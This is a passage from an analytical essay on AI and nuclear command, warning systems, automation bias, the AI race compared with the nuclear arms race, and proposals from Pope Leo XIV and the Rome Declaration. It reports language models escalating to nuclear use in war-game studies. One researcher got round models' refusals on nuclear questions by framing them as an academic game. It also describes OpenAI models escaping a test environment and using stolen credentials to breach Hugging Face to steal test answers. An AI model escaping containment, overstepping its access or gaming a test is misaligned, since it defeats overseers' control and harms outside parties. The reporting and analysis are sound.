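Human control is harder to judge in the case of Perimeter, a system that entered Soviet service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers,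 but the leadership did not adopt it.

With the officers in place, a person gives the launch order, but the officers would have few grounds for refusing to give it because the system that authorized them would also be almost their only source of information. Perimeter would therefore not meet a strict definition of human control. Yet Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, defended it as a safeguard against haste, since a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter may thus have weakened human control after an attack but strengthened it before one, when a mistake would start a war.

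A president might receive a one-page assessment, written by AI from satellite, radar and intelligence reports, that gives a 95% probability that missiles are on their way. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". A president could not recheck the data in that time, and the advisers in the room would have read the same page. The president would still have the authority to refuse to launch, but no particular reason to doubt the warning. The safest ground for refusing would be a general policy of never launching on a warning alone. A country can adopt that policy much more easily if its submarines would survive an attack, so having such submarines matters at least as much to the president's freedom to refuse as the AI software does.

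### War games between AI models

W. E. Moerner cited war games between AI models at Lindau. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings did not identify the study, but it was probably Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026.

Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a hidden score.

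In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the line that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear moves seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of them. On the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a time limit.

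The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, even though a strategic nuclear threat scores 850 and a threat called a "final nuclear warning" scores 950. In one game, Claude said it chose the strategic threat because this stayed "below actual nuclear use".

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear move with a more extreme one, never a milder one. A critical post on LessWrong took its title from this result, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The rules also rewarded escalation directly, because the side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

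In an earlier study with similar results, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had older models run several invented countries. The models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to nuclear use. Two studies from August 2026 suggest how much such results depend on the experiment's design. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, using thousands of variations of 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, a model had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, and no score to maximise. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only nuclear power in a board game on its last move. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 was tested in both August studies and in the experiment described before them.

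| Study | The decision | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Crossed the "tactical use" line in 64% of its games; never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |
| Touchent | One last move, with certain victory from a launch | Launched in every English-language run |

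This evidence could support calling GPT-5.2 either cautious or reckless, and the developers have since released newer models. But the inconsistency of the answers is itself a reason for caution. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, it sometimes chose a nuclear threat or strike and other times something milder. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs where its side was already winning, but in none of the Japanese ones. A government that consulted such a model might get different advice if it asked again or used another language.

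Jensen and colleagues also found that each of the eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. A model used as an adviser could do harm by readily suggesting threats, even if it never recommended a strike.

These simulations don't show what people would do in a crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that analysts hold war games to study human judgement under pressure, so games between language models provide data only about language models. They suggest, plausibly, that the models escalate because they learned from published strategy, which is full of threats and shows of resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Touchent's results are also limited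 by his method. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and the models might advise a real government differently.

The main limitation of these three experiments for the debate about human control is that no person received the models' advice. The experiments show what an AI adviser might recommend, but not whether a leader would follow a bad recommendation. The evidence on that question comes from older research on pilots and control rooms.

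### How people treat automated advice

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the advice in about two-thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

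A second person may not help much. In a follow-up published in 2000, the same group and a fourth colleague found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the computer had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This weakens the case for Chicago's two-person rule as a protection against bad machine advice, though the rule would still protect against one unstable or impulsive leader. After training about the bias, people followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many problems. In another of the group's experiments, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Moerner asked at Lindau who would be accountable if an AI system made a mistake, and this result suggests that the answer could affect how carefully people check the system.

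In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and then offered them advice, some of it from AI. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it, and people who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Senior politicians may well be among those who know only a little.

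These were students and survey respondents with nothing at stake, and officers in a nuclear warning centre might be more careful. Petrov was, and so were the American officers who saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens in November 1979. They contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and established that someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. They could do this because the stations' reports reached them separately. If AI merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, that assessment might be wrong less often, but officers would lose their easiest way of catching a mistake.

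### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such joint statement by the two countries, and it did not address anything leading up to that decision.

France and Britain have gone further, with a policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The word "informing" extends the policy to warning data and assessments. The United States used nearly the same wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

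The General Assembly adopted that resolution, number 80/23, on 1 December 2025. Mexico had proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution isn't legally binding, and states would report on their policies voluntarily. The delegates raise automation bias as a concern but describe it as a flaw in training data and software design. In the experiments, the bias lay in the people who used the software, so better software alone would not remove it.

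The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear powers had done so. Pakistan found the text too narrow, because AI can also create nuclear dangers outside command systems.

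France and Britain thus voted against a demand that differs little from their own policy. They probably objected to other countries setting the terms, not to human control itself, and wanted to keep the option of using AI in warning and planning. The United States also opposed wider UN rules. In November, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved both the draft and a broader resolution on military AI, which the American delegation warned could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

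A year later Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that "SI", the administration's name for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

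This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment than the narrower 2024 sentence. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent spoke of people being involved in decisions "that SI makes", which puts the machine in charge. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

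One could object that all these promises change no government's plans if no government wants an automated launch. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He was more concerned about decision support, where AI already advises human strategists.

The complaint is mostly right, but it assumes that governments will never be tempted to automate the launch decision. Perimeter shows that a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike may go a long way towards doing so. Payne also cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less room to back down. Governments may be more willing to promise human control before they are tempted than afterwards, and the promise gives diplomats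 wording to build on.

Human control over the launch decision would not have helped in the most worrying Soviet case of machine advice. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer model to warn when the United States might feel strong enough to strike first. According to a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board, the model rated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The programme's experts thought 60% safe, and by 1984 the rating had fallen to 45%. The computer had no control over weapons, but it may have strengthened fears that the Soviet leaders already had. A modern model that writes better could do so more persuasively.

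### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

The three Western nuclear powers have a serious argument that AI could bring benefits. Petrov's false alarm was an error of pattern recognition, and software that compared the satellite images with cloud cover and the angle of the sun might have caught it. AI could also spot a real launch sooner, giving leaders more time.

Fewer false alarms might not mean fewer mistaken launches, because leaders who trusted a warning system more could be more likely to act on its alarms. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If a system produces a serious false alarm every ten years and leaders would launch on one in a hundred of them, the risk is 0.1% a year. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century and leaders stayed equally sceptical, the risk would fall to 0.01%. But if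 they came to trust the system so much that they would launch on one false alarm in ten, the risk would return to 0.1%.

It would be reasonable for leaders to trust the better system somewhat more. Suppose the chance of a real attack were 2% a year, David Gross's estimate for nuclear war of any kind, and both systems detected every attack. An alarm from the old system would be real one time in six, and an alarm from the new one two times in three. If leaders became four times as willing to launch, to match that improvement, the new system would still cut mistaken launches by 60%. The benefit would disappear only if their trust grew much faster than the system's accuracy, which is the mistake people made in the cockpit experiments.

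Leaders would also struggle to judge the system's accuracy. As RSIS points out, there is little data for training or testing such software, and good results in simulations may not carry over to a crisis. A test lasting a few years cannot establish that a system makes only one serious error per century. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the software ignored certain threats, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis.

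One compromise would be to let AI cast doubt on an alarm but never confirm one. Officers would keep their separate sensor reports, and the software would look for innocent explanations such as sunlight or a training tape. An enemy who deceived the software could hide a real attack for some minutes, which is a smaller danger for a country that can retaliate afterwards. The Rome signatories' ban on reckless integration would rightly allow this use of AI.

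### Gaining time

Nikita Gryazin gives the most detailed response to the Rome Declaration on these points in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He thinks that a treaty deserves serious consideration but will take years, and that governments should meanwhile protect the time leaders have to check a warning and consult each other.

Gryazin also says that human control should at least require that leaders know which assessments AI has produced, can challenge their assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard them. These conditions are more precise than anything the Rome signatories or the two presidents offered. The first is hard to meet because AI may have filtered the data, translated the intercepts and summarised the reports before anyone writes the page that the president reads.

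Fail-safe reviews could show where this happens. Gryazin wants governments to check whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. They would repeat the review as the technology changed. The United States carried out a broad review of this kind in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021, so the idea is practical. But a government will keep most of the findings secret, so its rivals will learn little about whether its systems are safe.

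He cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. He argues that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, and that several independent barriers should keep AI tools from reaching data and functions they aren't authorized to use. He doesn't claim that a language model could break into a nuclear command system.

Most of Gryazin's other proposals adapt Cold War practice. Governments would test their hotlines regularly, open them where none exist, and agree on how to report AI failures and cyberattacks during a crisis. They would announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, so that nobody mistakes one for preparations to attack. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises already hold talks on reducing risk, and he wants those talks to cover human control and the use of AI-generated assessments in warning systems.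 For conventional forces, he suggests using as a model the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce large manoeuvres. An AI version could start with voluntary statements of how each state keeps people in control.

These measures would help most in a crisis that builds over days. They would help less if a president had only six minutes to decide, because waiting for the other side to answer the hotline might take most of that time. Gryazin's most useful proposal for that situation is de-alerting, which adds required steps before a launch, such as putting warheads back on missiles. If a launch took hours, nobody could order one based on an unconfirmed warning.

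The old objection to taking missiles off alert is that both sides might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's haste for preparation to strike. The danger is smaller for states with submarines at sea, because they can retaliate even if their land-based missiles are off alert. Russia and the United States have such submarines, but they have kept many land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes since the Cold War. Gryazin gives them a new reason to take these missiles off alert, but he doesn't explain how to overcome the distrust that has made them refuse so far.

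## Whether AI competition resembles the nuclear arms race

The Rome signatories call the competition to develop AI as dangerous as the nuclear arms race, and they want to "disarm" both. They have a good case that rivalry gives AI developers reasons to take risks they would rather avoid, as it did nuclear planners. But the comparison is a poor guide to what governments should do about those risks, because governments can count and destroy warheads, whereas AI is also a civilian technology that private companies build and sell.

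Others made the comparison well before the Rome assembly. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear analogy seems to have become the dominant one.

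People use the nuclear analogy to argue for opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Someone persuaded by the Rome signatories that AI resembles the bomb could conclude that their own country should acquire advanced AI first.

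### From rivalry to shared loss

The signatories' argument holds only if states and companies compete over AI, competition makes each of them take risks it would otherwise avoid, the result can be worse for all of them, including the winner, and an agreement can prevent that result.

There is plenty of evidence of competition. The US government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence, or AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are hurrying to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command systems.

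Competition isn't always a race, however. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country is racing when its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before others do. By AGI they mean AI at least as capable as the best people in every intellectual field. In mid-2025 they did not think such a race had begun, but they argue that a country that starts racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The original Manhattan Project shows that a government can race against a rival that is barely competing. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious programme to build one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, while nearly everyone else kept working on it.

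The second claim is plausible because safety tests and gradual releases take time, so a developer that skips them can move faster. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged at the Vatican in May 2026 that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Supporters of racing answer that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them to help with the research. This argument supports continuing to build better systems for researchers more than it supports releasing those systems before anyone has tested them properly.

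The third claim, that everyone could lose, may apply more strongly to AI than to nuclear weapons. A government's own warheads endanger it mainly through accidents or by provoking a rival. A highly capable AI system that escaped control would threaten its developer as much as anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state might start a preventive war if it believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance through AI. Among nuclear-armed states, such an attack would turn an AI race into a nuclear crisis even if nobody had put AI into a launch system.

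### When holding back pays

Whether an agreement can prevent this outcome depends on what a competitor would do if it knew the other side was holding back. The table gives one side's payoffs in two games, and the other side's payoffs mirror them. The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Swapping the two highest payoffs gives a trust dilemma.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
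|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This side races, the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This side holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless something punishes whoever breaks it. In the trust dilemma, a side that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to do the same, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It races only out of fear that the rival will. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do so is above two-thirds.

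Rivals who distrust each other will race in both games, so a race alone is not evidence of which game they are playing. The hydrogen bomb is an example. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. Stalin might have preferred to be the only one with the bomb, or he might not have been able to believe that the Americans would hold back.

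Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races for good. With the payoffs in the table, racing first gains a side 1 point now and loses it 1 point in every later round, so neither side gains by racing first if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. This helps explain how Washington and Moscow could agree to limit their missiles while remaining enemies. The same bargain would fail in AI if a single round could give the winner permanent control.

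Scholars disagree about which game-theory model best describes AI competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a country that pauses for safety while its opponent races becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both countries, and the risk of such a disaster might make them hold back.

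Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, include such disasters and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume, as arguments for racing usually do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. They argue that on those assumptions a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI so much that states should prefer mutual restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

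A model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, can produce either game. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause until it is safe. A state that races is more likely to win but, if it wins, runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both sides. How bad that catastrophe is, compared with the benefit of winning safely, decides the outcome. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas give these results:

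- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the first threshold falls to about 0.8, so smaller stakes make restraint easier. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which a leader with a large advantage pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement would have to give the laggard some other reason to stop.

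Whether the model points to a trust dilemma depends heavily on its 15% risk of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. At that risk, a leader would hold back if the catastrophe were more than 1.6 times as bad as victory was good, and human extinction would be far worse than that. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A president who thought that racing would bring the same gain in speed with only a 1% risk would hold back only if the catastrophe were about 38 times as bad as victory was good. Leaders who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore choose differently if they disagree on how likely it is.

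Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and setting up a safety institute does not show that a government would give up a lead. Public opinion gives governments some room to slow down. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

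How much the winner would gain is just as uncertain. The United States alone had the bomb for four years, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. This precedent counts against the idea that the first to succeed will dominate everyone else. Advocates of racing reply that self-improving AI could widen a lead much faster than a small stock of bombs could. If they are right, a second-place country might have no time to catch up, and the repeated bargaining of the Cold War would be a poor model for AI competition.

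AI competition probably includes both prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas. A company that gains customers by releasing a product early, or an army that gains an advantage from faster targeting, keeps much of the benefit while others bear much of the harm, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Fully automated self-improvement that nobody could halt looks more like a trust dilemma, because whoever started it could be among the victims. The Rome signatories' ban on that practice is therefore easier to reconcile with self-interest than their general slowdown of frontier AI.

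### Warheads and AI models

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarship, emphasises that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. It also reports that authors use the comparison for several purposes that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. For instance, a nuclear treaty can offer useful lessons about how rivals negotiate, even if nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles.

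States would give up more civilian benefits by restraining AI than by restraining nuclear weapons. Dismantling a warhead takes nothing from hospitals or factories, but slowing AI may delay medicines and economic growth. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this difference as a decisive reason not to base AI policy on the analogy, which goes too far because nuclear technology also has civilian uses. The NPT promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and the Rome signatories' proposal to share the benefits of AI could support a similar bargain. An AI bargain would be harder to enforce, since the same model can help a chemist look for a drug or a poison.

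Private ownership changes who has to agree. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might harm millions of people, to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She recognises that the harm would come later, through other people's use of the model. Her comparison leaves out that a company head answers to a government. Two rival companies in the same country may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but a law can bind both, whereas no higher authority could bind Washington and Moscow. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Domestic rules would at least stop companies from using domestic rivals as an excuse, though they could still point to competitors abroad.

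AI is also easier to copy. Soviet spies obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed reactors and plutonium before it could test a copy in 1949. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, needs only the chips to run the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies how quickly AI can spread as its main difference from nuclear technology. Training the most capable models still takes enormous computing power, so for now an agreement on frontier development would involve only a few competitors, but it could not control how a model is used once someone releases its weights.

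Easy copying could reduce the incentive to race, because winning is worth less if rivals can soon reproduce whatever the winner builds. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this makes a pause more attractive. But easy copying also brings in more competitors, and in most models of AI races, restraint becomes harder as their number grows.

The competitors also lack an agreed measure of strength. American and Soviet negotiators could count launchers and warheads, but no single number measures what an AI system can do, and a developer may keep its best models secret. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Similar mistakes about AI would be harder to correct. But theorists of AI races have found that knowing exactly where a rival stands can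 make a race more dangerous, because a developer that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners on safety to catch up. Openness about AI progress might therefore reassure rivals less than openness about missiles did.

The word "equally" is the hardest part of the comparison to defend, because the worst harms from AI are still forecasts, while the world has seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, that matches about eight years of nuclear risk at David Gross's estimate of 2% a year, or nearly 70 years at the 0.24% a year implied by the 2024 survey of nuclear experts. These figures describe different events and rest mostly on opinion, so they cannot establish that the two races are equally dangerous or that the danger from AI is smaller. Predictions can be correct before there is direct evidence, as when James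 Franck and his colleagues correctly predicted a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb.

*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford's security centre, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack may encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Governments that believe they must win or perish will not consider which parts of the competition are worth winning.

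Still, the similarities are serious. Both technologies could cause irreversible harm, and both give governments a reason to act on unverifiable fears about a rival. OpenAI, one of the competitors, has suggested that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel. These similarities support the Rome signatories' warning about rivalry, while most of the differences concern the remedy. Nikita Gryazin makes the same distinction in a European Leadership Network commentary, arguing that governments cannot consider the two races separately but need different instruments for each.

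### An "unarmed and disarming" peace

The declaration's subtitle, "Toward an Unarmed and Disarming Peace", comes from Leo XIV's first public words as pope. On the evening of his election, 8 May 2025, he greeted the crowd in St Peter's Square with the peace of the risen Christ, which he called "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering". That August, the Vatican Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026* (2025) described an unarmed peace as one that does not rest on fear, threats or weapons, and a disarming peace as one that can resolve conflicts, open hearts and create trust.

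Leo XIV (2025) developed both halves of the phrase in *Towards an “unarmed and disarming” peace* that December. He based "unarmed" on Jesus's command to Peter to put away his sword, and criticised nuclear deterrence as a relationship built on "fear and domination by force". He used "disarming" in an ordinary sense, as when a child's trust disarms an angry adult. He also cited John XXIII, who wrote in 1963 that states could not abolish their weapons unless disarmament reached "people's very souls". Leo condemned leaders who leave decisions about life and death to machines, but he did not yet speak of disarming AI.

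The Pope called for AI to be disarmed in his encyclical, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and presented ten days later. At the presentation, he said that the word was strong but "deliberately chosen", and that the moment needed words that attract attention. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) quotes him as connecting it to the church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He said that AI had to be disarmed "in a similar sense" and that "like nuclear energy" it had to serve everyone. These are different comparisons, because the church wants to abolish nuclear weapons, while nuclear energy is something to govern and share.

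In paragraph 110 of the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo defines disarming AI as freeing it from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he finds in business and the pursuit of knowledge as well as in armies. He describes a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, driven by a desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. He rejects the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern", and he wants to free AI from monopolies, open it to debate and restore it to the variety of human cultures. He says explicitly that this does not mean rejecting the technology.

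Leo also writes that "merely regulating" AI is not enough. His demand in paragraph 110 extends to who owns AI and who decides what it is for, so a well-regulated monopoly would not meet it. A commentary published by York St John University, *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* (2026), interprets the demand as a call for robust regulation so that AI serves only the common good, which is only part of what he wants.

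Leo's demands in the passages on war are closer to conventional arms control. He calls the TPNW "an important step" but fears it will remain largely symbolic without the major nuclear powers. He forbids handing lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, whatever the weapon, whereas the Rome signatories limit their ban to nuclear launches. He wants investigators to be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, so that nobody can blame the machine. He also asks for an international framework to "curb the technological arms race". He asks for slower adoption of AI "at times", while the signatories want to slow frontier development.

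### Three meanings of "disarm"

Disarmament usually means dismantling weapons. States can also keep a technology but restrain its most destabilising uses, as they would if they kept AI out of launch decisions. For Leo, disarming AI means ending the pursuit of domination through it. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly calls for nuclear weapons to be dismantled. For AI, it mainly calls for restraints on the most destabilising uses, although it borrows language from Leo.

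The shift in meaning is clearest where the declaration says, "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". For nuclear weapons, "disarm" means elimination, but for AI the same principle calls only for shared benefits, useful applications and some restraint. A government could therefore claim to have disarmed its AI by funding cancer research while it continued to compete for military superiority.

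The word's ambiguity probably helped the assembly agree. Church officials could take it to mean Leo's moral appeal, nuclear specialists could take it to mean arms control, and AI company employees could accept a text that leaves the technology in place. The word had an even broader meaning by 11 August, when the Vatican announced in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *World Day of Peace 2027* (2026) that the theme of the pope's next peace message is "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace".

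The meanings can also conflict. A developer that publicly released a powerful model's weights would weaken a monopoly, as Leo wants, but nobody could then restrain the model's most dangerous uses. Nuclear policy has always tried to limit who has bomb designs and materials. Conversely, the leading companies could agree to a slowdown that made AI safer and protected them from new competitors. None of the declaration's six principles would require the few countries and corporations that control the most advanced AI to give up that control.

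## Slowing or halting AI development, and checking that it happens

The Rome signatories want governments and companies to build the means for a joint slowdown, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. They also rule out one way of speeding AI up. Employees of the leading AI companies took nearly the same position two weeks later, and by December senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing which number a limit should use. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a rival company or country has slowed down. Nuclear arms control offers only partial help, because its inspectors had large, visible weapons to count.

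### What Rome asks of developers

The signatories want developers to be liable for their models' adherence to principles that the developers themselves publish. Unless governments set minimum requirements for those principles, this rule rewards vague promises. A company that promised its model would never help anyone write malicious software would be liable as soon as the model did so, but a promise of only a "responsible" model would be hard to break. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish long and detailed principles, would face a greater risk of liability than a company that published a paragraph.

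The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adds that AI should be aligned with humanity's interests, "including international law and respect for human rights". But international law mostly binds states, and courts would have to work out what it requires of a chatbot.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a simpler rule. In an essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, regardless of what they have promised or whether they complied with an AI law. An injured person would find this rule easier to use in court than Rome's. A company's published principles would still help as evidence of what it considered careful.

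The clause on recursive self-improvement forbids little that the industry defends. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The dispute will be over who decides whether a developer can monitor and halt its systems, which the signatories don't specify.

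An incident in July suggests that the developer should not be the only one checking. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI could presumably have switched the models off at any time, but during those days it did not know it had a reason to.

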